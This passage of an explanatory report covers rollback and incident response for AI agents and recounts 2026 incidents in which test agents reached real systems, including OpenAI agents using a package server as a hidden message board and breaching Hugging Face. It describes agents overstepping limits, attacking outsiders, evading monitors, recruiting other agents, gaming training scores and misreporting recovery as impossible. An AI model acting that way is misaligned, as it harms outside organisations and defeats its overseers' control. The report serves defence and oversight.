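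Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate way to restore a production database to a chosen moment, up to 7 days back on the cheapest plan that includes it and 28 days back on the Pro and Teams plans. What a rollback covers can also change between versions. In an earlier edition of Replit's documentation, a rollback left out the development database unless the user selected it.

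### GoEX: undo where possible, limits elsewhere

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design for agents whose actions people could correct afterwards, in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code that will perform it. In their system, an agent acts first, and the user then keeps the result or undoes it. This is reasonable only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is small, so GoEX includes a method for each case.

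When an agent sends a request to an online service, GoEX looks in a table for a matching reverse action. If there is none, it has a model write one and records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees nothing, but it is meant to limit the model to one mistake per kind of request. Even one mistake could be too many if the request deletes something important. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there. Preparation can also make some actions reversible. For instance, the system can save a copy of an e-mail before deleting it.

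GoEX offers two ways to undo changes to a database. With *reversal*, the change takes effect immediately and a model writes an operation to undo it, which GoEX first tests on a small imitation of the database. With *versioning*, the change stays open until the user accepts or rejects it. Versioning is more reliable, but other users may have to wait. GoEX handles files similarly, using Git for versioning.

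When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits which services the agent can access. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies credentials only for that service, so an agent asked to send a Slack message can't access the user's bank. This doesn't limit what the agent does within the permitted service. Patil and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person, which this restriction wouldn't prevent because the assistant needs the e-mail credential to do its job.

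### Holding changes back

It is more reliable to delay an effect until someone or something has confirmed it. With *staging*, the agent works on a separate copy that nobody else uses. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives each of several parallel attempts its own branch of the file system. It records the changes in each branch, applies those from the first branch to finish successfully, and discards the rest. This works well for files, but discarding a branch does not recall an e-mail that the agent sent while working in it.

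A *database transaction* does the same job inside one database. The database keeps enough information to restore the old values, and it applies either all of a group of changes or none. Once it commits the changes, the rollback command can't undo them. Waghmare and Sufi found that one tool for the SQLite database committed every update before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. They could still reverse an update if they had saved the old value, and their reversal went ahead only if nobody had changed the row since.

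E-mails and bank transfers need *delayed execution*. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation e-mail. The Atomix system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. When the agent tries to send the e-mail, Atomix queues it and notifies the agent. It releases the e-mail only when the whole group of actions is complete and any earlier work on the same bookings has finished. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail.

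Mohammadi and colleagues tested each method in 500 trials where the workflow failed and the agent's e-mail should not have gone out. Atomix sent none of the e-mails. A method that relied on compensation afterwards sent 400, and one that restored checkpoints and tried again sent 200. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, with faults injected into 30% of tool calls, Atomix finished 57% of tasks cleanly. Restoring checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, while the other methods finished 0 to 7%. Restoring checkpoints is therefore a good way to recover from crashes, but it does not reliably stop messages from being sent.

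Atomix depends on someone labelling the tools correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the e-mail tool, 300 of the 500 messages were wrongly sent. Atomix also can't control actions that bypass it, or make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If an agent sends two bank transfers, the first may go through before the second fails.

### Compensating for completed steps

Effects that have already reached outside systems can only be offset one by one. Database researchers described a method for this, called a *saga*, in 1987. Each step has a matching action that offsets it, such as cancelling a booking. The harness logs every step before it runs and adds the result afterwards. If a later step fails, the harness works backwards through the log and runs the matching actions, using recorded details such as the booking reference. It works backwards because later steps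 may depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to groups of agents, also saves the reasoning and context behind each step, so that the steps can still be offset much later or when the original agent is no longer available.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) moved this job out of the model and into ordinary software. RAC retries a failed step, then looks for an alternative, and rolls back only if both fail. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, its success rate was 99%, compared with 45% for a standard agent. In a harder task, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was set up to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs and the standard agent in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods,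 but neither reliably cancelled even two bookings.

A system can also run far more compensations than it needs. Perera and colleagues compared their system with SagaLLM, whose code they had to modify before it would run. In one test without the usual limits, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. When their own system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This is risky because an e-mail tool could be treated this way, and a rollback would then skip the message it had sent. It would be safer to assume that the tool does have side effects and alert a person.

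Sometimes the harness doesn't know whether there is anything to compensate for. Suppose an agent charges a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open-weight models on 12 business tasks. The agents completed 83.5% of trials without a fault. When the researchers cut off the confirmation in those same trials, the agents recovered in 46.7%. Simply trying again duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials.

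The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The key worked every time on the three tasks where the server supported it. On most of the other tasks, the server ignored the key and repeated the action. A private log kept by the agent barely helped, because it recorded the request but not whether the server had carried it out.

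Compensation also requires permission, so if responders revoke an agent's credential to contain an incident, any refund or cancellation that relied on that credential will fail. A company could give the recovery software its own credential, which would keep working after the agent's was revoked. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested rollback after an agent had lost its authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends authorising the compensation at the same time as the original action. It also warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have since acted on the same data.

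### Approval before final actions

When nobody can safely undo or delay an action, the last protection is to ask a person first. The harness stops the agent, shows the person the exact request, and records who approved it. It should then run only that request, because an approval to e-mail one customer is no use if the agent can change the address afterwards.

It is hard to decide when an agent should ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked out where different rules would have interrupted it. Some runs included attacks on the agent, and in 29 of these they could identify the harmful action. Asking only about the most severe actions would have caught 9 of the 29 and required 1,087 requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. Asking about every action that changes data would have caught 18, with 1,895 requests. Their own rule would have caught all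 29, with 1,904 requests, but the improvement came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way for information to leak.

That is about one and a half interruptions per ordinary task. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary tasks the agent had completed successfully would have run without an interruption. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully. The replay couldn't measure this because nobody was approving or refusing requests. It seems better to make as many actions as possible reversible and require approval only for the rest.

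### Estimating exposure

An operator can make a rough estimate of how many final actions an agent will take before anyone notices a problem:

exposure = actions per hour × hours until detection × share of actions that are final

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour, and 2% of them cannot be undone. If it runs for 10 hours before anyone notices a problem, it will have taken an average of 60 × 10 × 0.02 = 12 irreversible actions. Finding the problem after one hour would reduce the average to 1.2. Even then, if each action independently had a 2% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be about 70%.

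The share should come from the agent's own records, because a list of available tools doesn't show how often the agent uses each one. Waghmare and Sufi gave their most severe label to 115 of the 536 tools they catalogued, but an agent might use one of those tools constantly and never use the others.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats every final action as equally serious. One e-mail containing medical records could do far more harm than twelve unwanted calendar invitations. The call that wiped PocketOS's database would count as one action at most. An operator should therefore separately estimate the harm the worst single action could do and limit it directly, for example with a cap on payments.

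The formula also counts final actions that were correct, and it leaves out the cost of compensating for the incorrect ones. It uses a fixed share of final actions, although a reversible action can become final when a backup expires or a customer acts on wrong information. An agent that has gone wrong may also act much faster than usual, or take a different mix of actions than its records show.

### Restoring the 400 customer records

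Suppose the invented company's last backup ran at midnight, the agent deleted the 400 live records in the morning, and the customer called at 3 p.m. By then staff had taken 250 new orders and corrected 60 addresses.

Restoring the whole backup would bring back the 400 records and every duplicate, but it would lose the 250 orders and the 60 corrections. Some of the lost orders might already be out for delivery. A check that only compared the database with the backup would still report complete success, because the two would match exactly.

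The company should instead load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the records it needs. Finding the 400 records among the genuine duplicates is easy if the company's action log links each deletion to a session. Without such a log, staff could look for deleted records with no match in the live database. Unlike genuine duplicates, which should have left another copy behind, wrongly deleted customers probably have no record there.

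Before restoring each record, staff need to check what has happened since the deletion. A customer who couldn't log in may have opened a new account. Restoring the old one would then create another duplicate, and someone would have to decide how to combine the two. The database may also have deleted order histories with the customer records, in which case those need restoring too. Staff should switch off automatic messages before they start, or the system may send 400 existing customers a welcome e-mail.

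## Handling an AI incident from first alert to restart

Restoring the 400 customer records would repair most of the damage at the invented company, but staff still wouldn't know whether the agents were safe to switch back on. Security teams have long had written incident procedures, but mainly for break-ins. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices that cover cases where the agent's own behaviour is the problem.

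### Control incidents and near-misses

A *control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The limits may define the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be implicit, so the operator doesn't have to list every forbidden action. According to National Law Review, the agencies also count events outside cybersecurity, such as an agent moving machinery without authorisation or making an unapproved payment.

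One event can be both kinds of incident. If an agent breaks into another company's server, the agent's operator has a control incident and the other company has an ordinary intrusion.

A control incident, such as a single unauthorised payment, can be much smaller than a loss of control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results.

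A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to delete live records and fail because its account lacks permission. It helps to know why nothing worse happened. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, of Leiden University, sort near-misses in cybersecurity by whether a person or a system intervened, and whether the intervention was active or passive. A company can probably rely again on a manager who reads an agent's request and refuses it, but it can't rely on a token happening to expire an hour before the agent tries to use it.

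The most disputed part of the definition is the word "uninstructed", which excludes actions that an adversarial source directed. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that an agent reads (*prompt injection*) or train a hidden behaviour into the model (a *backdoor*). The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so these actions don't count as control incidents.

There are reasons for this exclusion. Attackers hijacking agents is a familiar problem, and existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks. An agent that departs from its task without an attacker may need different training or tighter limits, and counting the two together would make it harder to tell how often agents do this. But TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga,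 calls the exclusion a blind spot.

At the first alert, responders may not know whether an attacker was involved, as with the note in the customer file. They have to stop the agent and keep the evidence in either case, so they can use one procedure and apply the definition later, when investigators have found the source of the instruction.

### Preparing

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say deployers may use them too.

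| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and procedures ready. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

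The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. To finish its task, an agent may use a permission that ordinary software would leave unused. Operators should therefore give agents only the access the task requires, run them on machines they discard afterwards, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved destinations.

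They should also restrict *persistence*, meaning any way for activity to continue or resume after the operator stops it, such as planted code that reopens access later. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents copying model weights or running a model where nobody monitors it. An operator's stop command would not reach a copy running on someone else's machine.

Operators should test these controls before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend using both people and AI systems as mock attackers, but AI systems only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. Japan AISI assumes that incidents are inevitable and proposes assessing AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them.

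The second practice includes drills, outside auditors, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and severity scoring. Severity levels save time because staff can agree in advance who may act and whom they should tell. The invented company might use a scale like this one:

| Level | Example | Who may stop the agents | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database refuses a deletion outside the task | The harness stops the session automatically | The agent's owner, the same day |
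| 2 | An agent damages internal records that staff can restore | The engineer on duty | The security lead and the data's owner, within an hour |
| 3 | An agent exposes customer data or causes a loss that nobody can reverse | The engineer on duty, for all similar agents | Senior managers and lawyers, at once |
| 4 | An agent acts against an outside organisation or keeps going after a stop command | Anyone on duty, for every agent | The chief executive at once, and the outside organisation as soon as possible |

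The 400 deletions would start at level 2 and move to level 3 if staff found that some order histories couldn't be recovered. Staff who aren't sure which level applies should choose the higher one and lower it later.

Stopping an agent can do damage too. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) reports that the customers his Amazon Web Services team helps with incidents often improvise, and that their attempts at containment then cause more harm than the attacker did. Killing an agent mid-task can corrupt the systems that depend on its work, and rolling back a model can break other services. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each AI component that sets out what it does for the business, the ways to contain it, the downsides of each, and who may accept them.

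For the invented company, the first step would be to suspend the second agent's session, which would disrupt almost nothing. If the deletions continued, the engineer on duty would revoke the shared service account and halt every agent that uses it. If that failed too, the engineer would make the whole database read-only, and the company would stop taking orders. The head of operations might want to approve this last step, in which case the plan should also cover what the engineer does if the head of operations doesn't answer the phone.

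Saul suggests deciding who can approve each step by its effect on the business as well as by technical severity. This works when the company bears the harm itself, but less well when an agent threatens outsiders, because the company then bears the losses from stopping the agent but not the harm from leaving it running.

The agencies advise operators to shut down affected runs automatically, but to begin or resume a training run, test or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The stricter rule for starting makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some hours of work, while an unsafe restart may repeat the incident.

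### Detecting

To notice that an agent has gone beyond its task, the operator first has to define what the agent may do and which systems it may reach. The agencies recommend monitoring at four layers: the model's reasoning and outputs, the harness, the host (the machine that runs the agent) and the network. For example, if an agent described a harmless plan in its reasoning while sending network traffic to an unfamiliar server, an operator who read only the reasoning would miss the traffic.

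Operators can also plant *canaries*, which here means bait, not the small trial groups that providers use for new versions. A canary might be a fake password in a folder that no legitimate task requires. If anyone uses the password, the operator knows that an agent or an intruder has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

The monitors also need protection, so agents should have no way to alter the logs or interfere with monitoring. A monitor is often a language model, so text in an agent's output could mislead it, just as a planted note can mislead an agent. The agencies advise operators to treat everything a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. They also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, since an unmonitored agent could cause an incident without setting off an alert.

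### Stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

When an alert arrives, the harness should stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. Pausing is often better than ending a session because it preserves memory and unfinished files for investigators. But it is safe only if the agent can't keep acting through a process it started elsewhere.

Responders then look for other agents with the same problem. They can search by model version, but the affected agents may have something else in common. The invented company should check every session that used the shared service account and every session that opened the customer file containing the note. An agent built on a different model could have read the same note.

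The agencies recommend revoking the credentials that the agent accessed, which may include some that its operator didn't give it, as in the PocketOS deletion. Ending the agent's process doesn't cancel a token, so anyone with a copy can still use it. Responders also rebuild any compromised environment and look for backdoors and hidden communication channels. TechRadar adds places that a deployer might overlook, including newly authorised apps, published software packages and notes left for other agents.

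Responders should copy an environment before they wipe it. The agencies ask operators to keep model weights and intermediate training checkpoints, the environment, sandbox and network logs, and the actions the controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. Rejected actions are useful because they show what else the agent tried. Checkpoints matter because a model still in training keeps changing, and a later version may not behave like the one that caused the incident.

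MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. National Law Review advises companies to resolve this tension before an incident, because their own privacy rules may require them to delete records that investigators will need.

People should verify the key facts, and the agencies also suggest cross-checking them with AI models from outside the misbehaving model's family, since a model from the same family might have the same fault. The agent's own explanation needs to be checked against the logs. Replit's agent, for instance, wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible.

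### Restarting

Before a restart, operators rebuild the system from verified copies of the weights, harness code, tool configurations and *container images* (packaged copies of the software environment). They fix or report any vulnerability the agent used. They then check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and record who approved the restart and what risk remains.

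They should also verify that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. They can feed the recorded actions to the new monitor and see whether it raises an alert. This is easy and repeatable, but it can't show what the agent would have done after the controls blocked its first attempt. It might have stopped, or it might have tried something the monitor would miss. They can also run the agent again in a copy of the original environment. This tests how the agent responds to the controls, but its actions may differ on each run.

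A few successful reruns are therefore weak evidence that the new controls work. If the controls missed 14% of the agent's attempts at the harmful action, they would still stop all of 20 attempts about 5% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 attempts without a miss. For the same reason, OpenAI's decision to restore only limited, monitored access to its long-horizon model was sensible.

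Incidents during training need extra care because the model is still learning. Suppose an agent gets a high score on a training task by copying the answers from a server outside its permitted environment. If the developer restarts the training and keeps that score, the model becomes more likely to copy answers again. Penalising every run that a monitor flags is also risky, because the model may learn to avoid the penalty by copying answers in ways the monitor misses, rather than by not copying them.

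The agencies recommend *training-safe recovery*, which means recovering without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. A developer could discard the affected runs, return to a checkpoint from before the incident, and close off the server. It could also keep one monitor whose findings never influence training. If that monitor kept finding the behaviour after the others stopped, the model would probably have learned to hide it from the others.

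### Reporting

Operators should start informing others before recovery is complete. The agencies ask them to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses, and want these reports to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to systems.

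The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry group, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, and incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond, and against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet those deadlines and so have an interest in longer ones, but an early report can easily be wrong about the cause.

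### The UK AI Security Institute's response

Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes an incident of this kind in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between July 25 and July 28, the institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, declared an incident, and contained it within about an hour of discovery.

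An hour is fast, but it covers only the time after the discovery. The test had been running since July 25, and nobody was watching the agents' actions live. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute hadn't built its monitoring for live review. The alert came from network traffic, which is a good reason to monitor more than one layer. The most serious attempt failed because an outside software maintainer, independently of the institute's containment, refused to accept malicious code from an agent.

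The incident also tests the new definition. The agencies include implicit limits, and contacting real people to deceive them surely breaches one, though an operator could argue that the agents broke no rule because the institute had deliberately given them internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. The agents' influence on each other is harder to classify. One left instructions and account details that agents in later runs found and used. If the first agent counts as an adversarial source, then the later agents were acting on instructions, and those actions wouldn't be part of a control incident. It would be odd to count fewer actions as part of an incident because one misbehaving agent had recruited others.

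The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and in August announced three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of the design of its tests and their environments. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, it reported that it had made all three and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

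This is a good model for a restart, although the institute finished the work two weeks before the US agencies published their practices. The institute stated its conditions in advance, so outsiders could compare them with what it later reported. However, it set those conditions itself, and reporting that it has added monitoring doesn't show how often the monitoring works.

### Anthropic's review of old test runs

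Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The runs went back to April, but Anthropic disclosed the incidents only at the end of July. The Indian Express reports that the company paused the affected tests while it added safeguards.

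Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the runs, it would have had only a 3% chance of finding at least one of the three. Checking a random half would have missed all three about one time in eight. To find events this rare, an operator has to keep and search records of every run, which in practice means using software for the first pass.

The immediate cause was a mistake in the test environment, which the outside firm Irregular had supplied. Claude had internet access, although Anthropic had told it that it did not. The models reacted differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed that it was on the live internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. An internal research prototype concluded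 that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Correcting the environment would prevent a repeat of the accident, but it wouldn't change a model that continues after recognising that its target is real. Recovery therefore also has to deal with the model's behaviour. The agencies' definition allows for a combination of human error and model behaviour, because their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake.

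The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet in tests by Irregular, again because of a misconfiguration. Irregular told OpenAI that the issues were no longer active and that it had added safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI train different models, so a search for agents with the same weights would not have connected the two cases. Operators who share a supplier need to warn each other, or the supplier has to warn all of them.

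### Guidance for deployers and victims

The TechRadar piece argues that the October practices neglect most of the organisations that need help. By its count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions during training or tests between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written mainly for them. (The author puts the likely total at over 80 cases, but that is a personal tally.)

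The piece also objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. This matters most to a deployer whose agent runs on a vendor's machines, because the deployer has to rely on its own systems' login and activity logs. The agent doesn't write those logs, so they are also independent evidence, but they may not be kept long enough. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and the piece notes that companies typically keep such logs for only 90 days.

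The author's company may benefit if businesses take this advice, but others have raised the same concern. Saul, who also works for a vendor, lists the management of "non-human identities", such as service accounts and tokens, among the three areas where his customers most need to prepare. Executive Gov reports that participants in NIST's workshop also called for stronger control of these identities. The October practices do tell operators to limit access and revoke credentials, and Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to monitoring.

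Victims have more guidance than the piece suggests, because a break-in by someone else's agent is an ordinary intrusion, and responders can follow NIST's general guide, SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that earlier editions helped organisations set up incident response as a new function, while the 2025 revision treats it as part of the whole cybersecurity strategy. The older approach had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The third revision, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The October practices build on this revision, but combine the first three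 functions into a single preparation stage and make reporting a separate stage.

Two other documents are more specific to AI. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), from an industry group, aligns its advice with the third revision and separates the provider's responsibilities from the customer's, which is useful because a customer can revoke its own tokens but can't preserve or replace a provider's weights. CISA's playbook, written with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), covers the voluntary sharing of information about attacks on AI systems. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes the playbook's checklist, which covers what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected. The playbook would help a company tell others about an incident, but it is not a full procedure for running the response.

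In May, CISA and its foreign partners published joint guidance on agents, which National Law Review overlooks when it calls the October practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them rigorously, and make clear who is accountable. It mainly covers how to design, deploy and operate agents securely, so a company whose own agent has just used a valid permission to do something harmful still has little official guidance for its situation.

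NIST's workshop report, Internal Report 8621, acknowledges several of these gaps. Participants wanted common formats for documenting incidents and records of an agent's reasoning and actions that ordinary security tools don't capture. They also wanted containment based on an agent's permissions as well as the machine it runs on, and contracts that require vendors to notify customers and hand over evidence. Without such a contract, a deployer may know that its agent deleted something but have no right to the evidence that would explain why.

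MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering dividing it in two. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. NIST also plans to examine its guidance on log management and information sharing, and to set up a group where organisations can compare experiences. Part B would be most useful to the invented company, whose agent deleted the records through an account with permission to delete them. NIST has not committed to writing Part B, and its plan has no deadlines.

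## How OpenAI and Hugging Face traced and contained the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months before the US agencies published their practices. Both companies investigated, at first without knowing that they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

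OpenAI ran an internal package server that the agents could install software from. The agents also misused it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's staff came across signs of this misuse three times before the break-in.

### Signals before the break-in

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board or how much the messages mattered.

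The next sign came on June 27, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the scanning may have looked like a normal part of the test. But the responders had also found that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, which was not part of the test. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, and they kept using it for another week.

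Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package server, which stopped working. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas for packages) and added programs that could run commands. Together, these meant that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then removed a shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, and brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the server software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

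Much of OpenAI's response was good practice. It kept the evidence, cut off access and fixed the known weakness. But the agents' behaviour was the larger problem. Although rebuilding the server happened to erase the messages, it did not change the models' tendency to look for such a channel. Some of the agents that resumed work ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available.

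The rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6. But by just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed.

People at OpenAI therefore knew about the message board in late May and again on June 27, but the leaders responsible on July 5 did not. The agencies' later advice that senior leaders approve a restart would not have helped much, because leaders can only weigh risks they have been told about. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

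### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data, and this system flagged the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents moved through several internal clusters (groups of connected machines) over the weekend. The company cut off their access on Monday, July 13.

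According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the attackers rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Hugging Face therefore had to fix the flaws that let them in, remove their footholds across the affected clusters, rebuild the compromised machines, and replace the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

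The attack had weakened before Hugging Face ended it. The outside researchers who later studied OpenAI's records found that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped around the start of July 12. The researchers do not know why. The transcripts support July 13 as the date when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive material inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and advises other companies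 to have a suitable model ready before an incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it produced the fuller reconstruction. The company recovered logs from an outside sandbox the agents had used and matched them with logs from its own platform. It recovered about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and July 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. Hugging Face's own logs would have shown little of the first two days, because the agents had not yet reached its production systems.

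Even so, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents these were. When it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it described an autonomous agent system that seemed to use a harness built for security research. It did not know which model was involved, or whether that model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one without any. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker.

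### How the two investigations met

OpenAI read the disclosure as a Hugging Face customer, and on July 17 it asked the company whether the breach had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI received another alert two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when its security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions linked to the package server. Responders connected the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face. Following the agents' trail, they found an account where the agents had been keeping files on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Files preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 so that it could replace them.

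Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. It added that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to cancel the credentials.

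None of these clues would have been conclusive alone. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too, and OpenAI treats the match only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The password for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. The server name pointed to OpenAI more directly, but attackers often work through other people's machines, so the server could have belonged to another victim. Together, the three matches are much harder to explain as a coincidence, especially as OpenAI could compare them with records of what its agents had done.

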